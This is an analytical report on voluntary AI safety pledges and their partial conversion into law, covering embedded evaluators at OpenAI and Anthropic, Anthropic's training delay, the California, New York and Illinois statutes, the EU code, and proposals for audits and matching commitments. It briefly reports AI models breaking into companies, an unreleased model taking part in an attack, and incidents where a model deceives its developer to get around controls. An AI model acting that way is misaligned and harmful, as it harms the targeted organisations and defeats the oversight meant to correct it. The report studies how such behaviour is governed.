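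| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". If it finds a serious problem in an internal-only model, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. That restriction is especially awkward because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack over the summer.

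In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

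OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Korbak may not be impartial about his former employer, but readers can easily check his concern about access against the published terms. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may hesitate if they think they could be fired for speaking openly.

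### Less than promised, but more than before

OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's promise, but they probably go deeper than its earlier practice. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments of its frontier models. Now some assessors can also examine training records and unfinished versions of a model, and METR is due to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has broken a demanding promise, at least for now, but still did more than it used to. This is the reverse of the usual worry about voluntary pledges, which is that companies keep promises that require nothing new.

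The White House accord's role is less encouraging. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, and these pilots may well meet that requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. A weak joint pledge can therefore help a company retreat from a stronger promise, because the company can describe what it did as compliance.

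OpenAI also hasn't tied the pilots to a lasting rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, already sets out standing commitments. If OpenAI added embedded assessments there, California's rules on safety frameworks would require it to justify removing them, whereas it could end a pilot without justifying it. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by setting out three levels of access. Evaluators at the upper two can publish without its approval, subject to redactions. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and its other partners have less access than METR.

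### What METR could see at Anthropic

A separate METR study of Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can achieve. Over about eleven weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project had begun well before the September promise, so the incidents didn't prompt it.

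METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that unreleased models were behind the acceleration, so outsiders who followed only public releases could easily have missed it. METR also said Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

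Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and will come up whenever evidence of danger is also a useful trade secret.

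The study also raised the question of whether Anthropic had already reached one of its own danger thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to its policy, so the company had changed the threshold shortly before outsiders began asking whether it had crossed it. Even if Anthropic had clearly crossed it, the company might not have had to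 delay, because its promise to do so depends on what its competitors have.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a later release for one model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) was more specific, reporting that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by then.

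Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised the standard it had to meet before training its next generation of models. The delay sets Anthropic back in a close race. Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. However, Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after a stock market flotation that raised $81 billion, when it could better afford to wait.

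Six weeks is short compared with the acceleration METR found. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old rate would still bring about 1.7 times the old progress (1.9 × 46/52). The actual slowdown will be smaller because Anthropic can keep using the internal models that speed up its research.

Other measures may last longer than the delay. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It could reassign those employees within weeks, but it has little reason to undo the fixes or dismantle the clusters.

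### Companies that did not follow

More companies supported slowing down than acted on it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. A company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it slows its own work. Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposed the call. Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid development because it sells the chips that AI companies use for training.

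Google's handling of its own case also doesn't suggest that the incidents made every company more open. According to KTVU, Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The uneven response makes Anthropic's restraint harder to sustain, since less cautious rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei has called for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of models they consider too risky, which would bind those rivals too. He still opposes a full stop to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

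The optimistic view, that shallow commitments deepen over time, has some support so far. Two companies gave up time or revenue without a clear duty to do so, and outsiders have learned things that no earlier pledge would have revealed. The pessimistic view is strongest for the pauses, which depended on the companies' own judgment and weren't required by any rule. Better evidence will come in early 2027. Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are ready for the next training run, and OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment.

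## How far AI pledges have been turned into law

Three American states and the European Union have made parts of the voluntary pledges binding, mostly those about disclosure. The European rules also include a counterpart to the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model, but no state has enacted one.

### A federal order that lasted less than fifteen months

The White House commitments of July 2023 led to binding federal rules within about three months. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that invoked the Defense Production Act. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and its red-teaming results. The July signatories had already promised to test their models and protect their weights, so the order mainly added a duty to report,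 and it set no standard that a model had to meet.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which he could do without asking Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finished it. The order was therefore less durable than the pledges it codified, which nobody formally withdrew. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in state law.

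### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which went much further than the White House commitments. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener defended the bill by saying that companies had already committed to the safety testing it required.

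Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that he then convened a working group to propose a policy. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 requires a published safety framework and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. Legislators removed its audit requirement shortly before passing it.

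The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislators later repeated this almost word for word. Both states therefore treated the pledges as a reason to legislate rather than a substitute for legislation. But the provisions that went well beyond the pledges failed. This fits the research on public opinion, which suggested that a pledge makes it easier to pass a law requiring the same things and harder to pass a stricter one. But Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 concerned its design, so the pledges may have had nothing to do with its failure.

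### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memo, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

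New York's law goes beyond California's in some respects. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can also write rules, so it may be able to raise some requirements without a new statute.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes significantly further than the other two states' laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

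The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. Within thirty days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

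But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. As with Responsible Care's audits, a company that promised little could pass easily. Developers have until 2028 to find an auditor. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

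### Europe's voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union combined a pledge with a statute. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to meet those duties, though they may demonstrate compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

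Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* with the help of working groups. It covers models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | European code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
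|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Start | Duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, enforcement a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and whistleblowers, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
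| Who sees the framework | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public | The public | The public |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Companies disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same | Yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

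In all three states, companies must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Which promises became duties

The Seoul commitments of 2024 provide the closest match to these laws, since they also concern frameworks for severe risks.

| Seoul promise | European code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Adopt one and send it to the AI Office | Publish one and comply with it |
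| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define which risks are acceptable | Describe how the company sets and assesses danger thresholds |
| Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks stay too high | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria | No equivalent, unless the company's framework contains one |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose their involvement; in Illinois, also undergo an audit |
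| Explain changes of approach | Keep a changelog | Publish a justification |

State law leaves most of the content to the company. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and security. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* goes somewhat further by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three states sets a level of danger at which a company must act.

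In all three states, the legal force comes from another clause, under which a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. A company that broke its Seoul promise to follow its framework risked only criticism, so the threat of a fine makes the promise more credible.

Making companies' own pledges legally binding also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months but tests them after four, while another promises to test "periodically" and tests after a year. Only the first, more careful developer has clearly broken the law. In the Singapore experiment, fines helped players keep their pledges but didn't make the pledges more ambitious. The law's fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, so lawsuits and bad publicity probably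 matter more.

The laws also cover some statements outside the framework. California forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have run a dangerous-capability test could therefore break the law even if its framework never mentioned the test.

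### What a company must do when it revises its framework

California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". New York and Illinois adopted the same requirements.

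The European code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, as Zhu explains. Each update needs a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the company must give the update to the AI Office within five business days.

Neither set of rules expressly forbids a company from weakening its framework. A Californian developer could change "will" to "may" throughout, publish the new version and justify the change by saying that its competitors promise less. The attorney general doesn't have to approve the change or accept the justification. The rules also allow a framework to ossify, because a company can review it every year without changing it.

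The European code sets a limited minimum standard. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. A company that fell far behind good practice could therefore breach the code, even if it documented every change to its framework. But this standard may offer little protection if the leading developers all loosen the same promise, as they did with their pause commitments.

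Zhu objects to both regimes mainly because a company can satisfy them without listing each change. He also found little sign that the Californian rule had made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of significant changes in revisions published before the law took effect and 67 percent in later ones. There were only eight revisions to compare, so the increase may be due to chance.

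xAI's revision of June 2026, which by Zhu's count changed most of the commitments in its safety framework without explanation, raises a more specific question. If that document is xAI's framework for the purposes of Californian law, it is hard to see how changes on that scale could be immaterial, and a justification was due within thirty days.

Some companies now have more than one relevant document, which makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. In the framework, Anthropic promises a changelog and justifications within thirty days, in wording close to SB 53's. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the framework's three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

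If only the compliance document counts as a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could loosen its scaling policy without triggering the statutory duty. But the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which seems to cover both documents. Until a court or the attorney general decides which documents count, a company may be able to put its legally binding promises in one document and its more ambitious ones in another.

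### Little enforcement yet

Most of these rules are too new to have a record of enforcement. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

An early dispute over California's SB 53 shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can publicise such a complaint but can't sue the company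 over it.

The narrow definition of a reportable incident is another obstacle. California's "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, a break-in by an AI agent counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

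Some of the 2026 break-ins might meet that test, but a company could argue that most did not. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines help only once a company accepts that it has something to report. The public would also learn little from the reports, because all three states exempt them from disclosure and will publish only anonymised summaries.

### What companies asked for

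In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Governor Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

In August 2025, OpenAI came closer to saying that voluntary commitments made a state law unnecessary. It asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An Illinois bill would have given developers a similar option. California adopted only a small part of the idea, letting companies follow federal rules on incident reporting if the state finds those rules at least as strict as its own.

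Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competition from pushing them to cut back on those practices. This fits the prediction that a company will support a law that requires what it has already pledged. OpenAI also became more favourable, welcoming SB 53's route to agreement with federal rules. In December 2025, both companies said they supported New York's weakened act but still asked for a federal law.

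AI companies and their leaders were less conciliatory in their political spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund a group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation. A company's statement about a single bill therefore doesn't fully show what the company or its leaders want from the law.

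### Federal attempts to stop the states

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) presents SB 53 as following the measure's defeat. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

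In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed her state's act shortly afterwards. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois went on to pass the strictest of the three state laws. But Congress could still override them all, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

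The Trump administration's safety measures, including its June 2026 scheme for reviewing new frontier models, have so far been voluntary. Companies could follow federal rules instead of the Illinois law only if those rules required equivalent audits, which the voluntary review scheme does not.

### Existing practice or a higher standard

California's law mostly made existing practice compulsory for developers that already had a framework. These developers can still weaken what they promise, but they can no longer withdraw the document. The law also added some duties that the pledges lacked, including an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from models that a company uses internally. These summaries could be valuable because outsiders know least about unreleased models. They are due every three months unless the company chooses another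 reasonable schedule. In New York, a different schedule needs the state's approval.

The laws require more change from developers that never made a pledge than from those that did. Alibaba, for example, has no safety framework but easily exceeds the revenue threshold. If it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it in New York, it will have to publish a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere. The laws have therefore done more to bring new developers under the commitments than to deepen the commitments themselves.

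Illinois is the main exception in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audits as part of a move from companies' own accounts of their compliance to independent verification. No joint pledge had required a yearly audit when the law passed. The White House accord followed less than three months later with a similar but weaker audit pledge. Its signatories are due to hire their auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Once it begins, the law will require more than the accord, so the accord's audit pledge will add little for companies the law covers.

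## Mechanisms that could make a shallow pledge deepen

California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but they also let it rewrite the framework to promise less. Six mechanisms might strengthen these promises. A developer could adopt a rule against weakening its framework, or list every change it makes, without anyone's permission. Conditional commitments require a rival willing to take part, and audits require outsiders with access. Governments would have to provide most of the benefits reserved for developers that promise more, and any law that applies by default.

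### A review date and a rule against weakening

One mechanism would require all developers to revise their safety frameworks on the same date, perhaps every six months, with no new version promising less than the last. The idea comes from climate diplomacy, where the Paris Agreement has an unenforced version. AI law has so far adopted only the review, not the rule against weaker promises.

Someone would have to decide whether a new version is weaker. That would be hard for a revision like Meta's in 2026, which added many commitments but gave up a central promise.

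The problem would be easier if companies stated the most risk they would accept, as a probability and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends this partly because it makes later weakening visible. If a company changed its limit from a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it had lowered its standard. But all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining such a limit, so the rule would protect few firm promises.

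A rule against weakening may also make companies promise less at the start. Players in the ratchet experiment by Gallier and colleagues started cautiously for this reason. A developer that thought it could probably test its models every month might promise to test them only once a year.

The rule could also keep bad measures in place. A strict version would have forced Anthropic to stay on its three-month testing schedule even after it found that the schedule made its tests worse.

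One reply is that the rule could protect the level of safety rather than the method, so a developer could replace a test if an outside reviewer agreed that the new one was at least as good. The rule could also take effect only after a trial year, to avoid discouraging ambitious first pledges. A milder version would let a developer weaken its pledge with ninety days' notice, whereas California lets a developer justify a change up to thirty days after making it. These exceptions would answer most of the objections, but the rule would barely constrain a developer that could decide for itself when they apply.

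### A list of every change and its direction

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Microsoft, for example, might report that its framework now calls for discussing possible improvements every twelve months instead of every six, and label the change as weaker. Readers could check this against the old and new versions of the framework.

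Publishing the previous version of a framework alongside the current one would take developers little effort, since they already have both. It would also help auditors, because an auditor who reads only the current version will treat a weakened promise as the standard, without knowing the company used to promise more.

Zhu's data give some support to the idea that lists disclose changes better than essays. Companies that itemised more changes left fewer of them unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58), while the correlation with the length of the explanation was weaker (−0.24). With only eight revisions, neither figure is precise. In one revision he examined, Anthropic's published redline marked all five material changes, but the accompanying explanations identified only three under his strict standard.

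A redline isn't quite what Zhu has in mind, because it marks a corrected comma and an abandoned promise the same way. He warns that developers could comply in form only, by marking every edit without pointing out the important ones. Companies may also be least thorough about the changes that matter most. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

Even a perfect list would deepen a pledge only if somebody reacted to it. OpenAI announced its clause on competitors, and Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promise to pause. Neither company reversed its change. A list makes it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed, but a company willing to accept criticism can still weaken one.

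### Promises that take effect when a rival matches them

Many promises in safety frameworks depend on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can help novices make biological weapons, the developer must add stronger security and monitoring. A matching commitment instead commits a developer to adopting a safeguard once named competitors have committed to the same one, which is the reverse of a competitor-contingent clause.

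An example with two developers, A and B, shows what matching can achieve. Each is deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| A does not adopt | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Suppose both developers simply promise to adopt the safeguard. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A loses 2 by keeping its own and gets 0 by breaking it. Either way, A does better by breaking its promise, and so does B. Both therefore break their promises and get 0, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Bad publicity would make each developer keep its promise regardless of what the other did, but only if it lowered the payoff from breaking it by more than 2.

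Now suppose that each developer can sign a commitment that takes effect only if the other signs the same one. If both sign and comply, each gets 3. If only A signs, its commitment never takes effect and both get 0. Signing therefore can't leave A worse off than not signing, and B can no longer get 4 by letting A go first. Both commitments should start on the same day, because if each developer promised to adopt the safeguard only after the other had, both could wait forever.

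Once the commitments are in force, developers are again tempted to cheat. If A secretly leaves out the safeguard, it gets 4 instead of 3, and B loses 2. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough to cancel the agreement and leave both developers with 0. Cheating then brings A an average of 4(1 − p), which is less than 3 only if p is above 25 percent. If undetected cheating brought A 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 70 percent of cheats. Verification therefore has to improve as a lead in AI becomes more valuable.

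B also needs a reason to trust A. Without inspections, an honest B should sign only if it thinks A is more than 40 percent likely to comply. At exactly 40 percent, B's expected gain is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* contains a real commitment of this kind. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This states an expectation rather than a promise, and it names no rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

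*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, supplies some of those rules. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers pause similar work. They resume once they have put adequate safety measures in place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells all the developers when to pause.

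OpenAI's charter contains an older, one-sided promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out, the charter doesn't make clear which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. OpenAI could therefore always deny that the condition had been met. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to individual researchers, who would pledge to pause their work under certain conditions.

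Verification is the hardest part of deepening a pledge. Anthropic notes that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a government can conceal a missile silo. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any promise about pace. But evaluators at two companies can't establish what a third is doing.

A rival can also refuse to take part. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Any Chinese developer can block a matching clause that requires all of them to join, but without that requirement the signatories have to accept the risk of falling behind.

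*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which rival companies that maximise profit can sometimes keep to a safe pace without government intervention. They are more likely to do so when safety research advances quickly, when going too fast is very dangerous, and when the companies care more about the future. But even very fast safety research doesn't rule out both companies racing. A matching clause could help here by giving each company a reason to expect restraint from the other.

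### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its justification, and a joint pause could count as one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, are also evidence that the companies made an agreement. A safety justification may not protect the companies, because the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price.

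On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies largely on the other companies' public support for Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Unilateral pauses are therefore the least exposed to a lawsuit, but they also leave rivals freest to exploit them.

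Officials and lawyers mostly oppose an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His concern is reasonable, since established companies could use safety rules to keep out newcomers. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but saw value in clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies.

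Antitrust guidance could help with some forms of cooperation. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq suggests this as a model for AI safety. Such guidance would be less useful for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Existing laws that protect joint research also offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

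A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that four weeks later the department withdrew a letter from 1987. A letter could therefore reassure companies for now, but they couldn't count on it to protect a long-term agreement, and it couldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

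Felstead's strongest reply is that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a specified danger threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Until then, companies could start with matching commitments on security measures or testing methods, which restrict output less directly than a pause does.

### Independent audits with published results

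An independent auditor would check whether a developer kept its promises and publish the results. The White House accord includes an audit but not publication of the results, while Illinois will require both. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require independent audits, according to Tam in *United States*, but none has become law. The largest developers could afford an audit, but many have little internal auditing to support one. Seven of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on internal audit.

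Auditors also need a measurable promise to check against, which Responsible Care's audits of management systems lacked. If a framework commits the developer to "appropriate" testing, the auditor can confirm that some testing took place but not that it was enough.

The auditor must be able to give bad news without losing income it depends on. Even under the Illinois rules on fees, a disappointed developer can hire another auditor the next year. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, questions the independence of Anthropic's evaluators and states that the company is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large could make any firm reluctant to upset its client, even a firm acting in good faith.

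Separating the auditor's income from the client's approval can help. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the reform, a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. But these auditors were checking emissions against legal limits that a regulator could enforce, while AI auditors usually have only the company's own promises to check against.

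Better safety work may also encourage companies to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the White House accord as a race between AI companies. In the model, if audits make safety research more productive, the companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. The accord's audits don't limit speed, so a separate pledge would have to.

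### Benefits for companies that comply

In the example with developers A and B, a reward could get both to adopt the safeguard, which the plain promise couldn't do. Each developer would adopt it in return for a benefit worth more than 2, even if its rival didn't. Harstad uses similar reasoning to argue for benefits that only members can enjoy.

Governments could reward companies that meet a standard by buying AI services only from them. Insurers could charge these companies less, and legislators could protect them from some lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against certain claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their models.

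Federal prosecutors may soon offer a modest benefit of this kind. On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (Eslinger, 2026, *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*). The guidance emphasises continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Prosecutors already consider compliance when deciding how to treat a company suspected of wrongdoing, so good controls might earn it more lenient treatment. This gives little incentive to companies that don't expect to face prosecutors.

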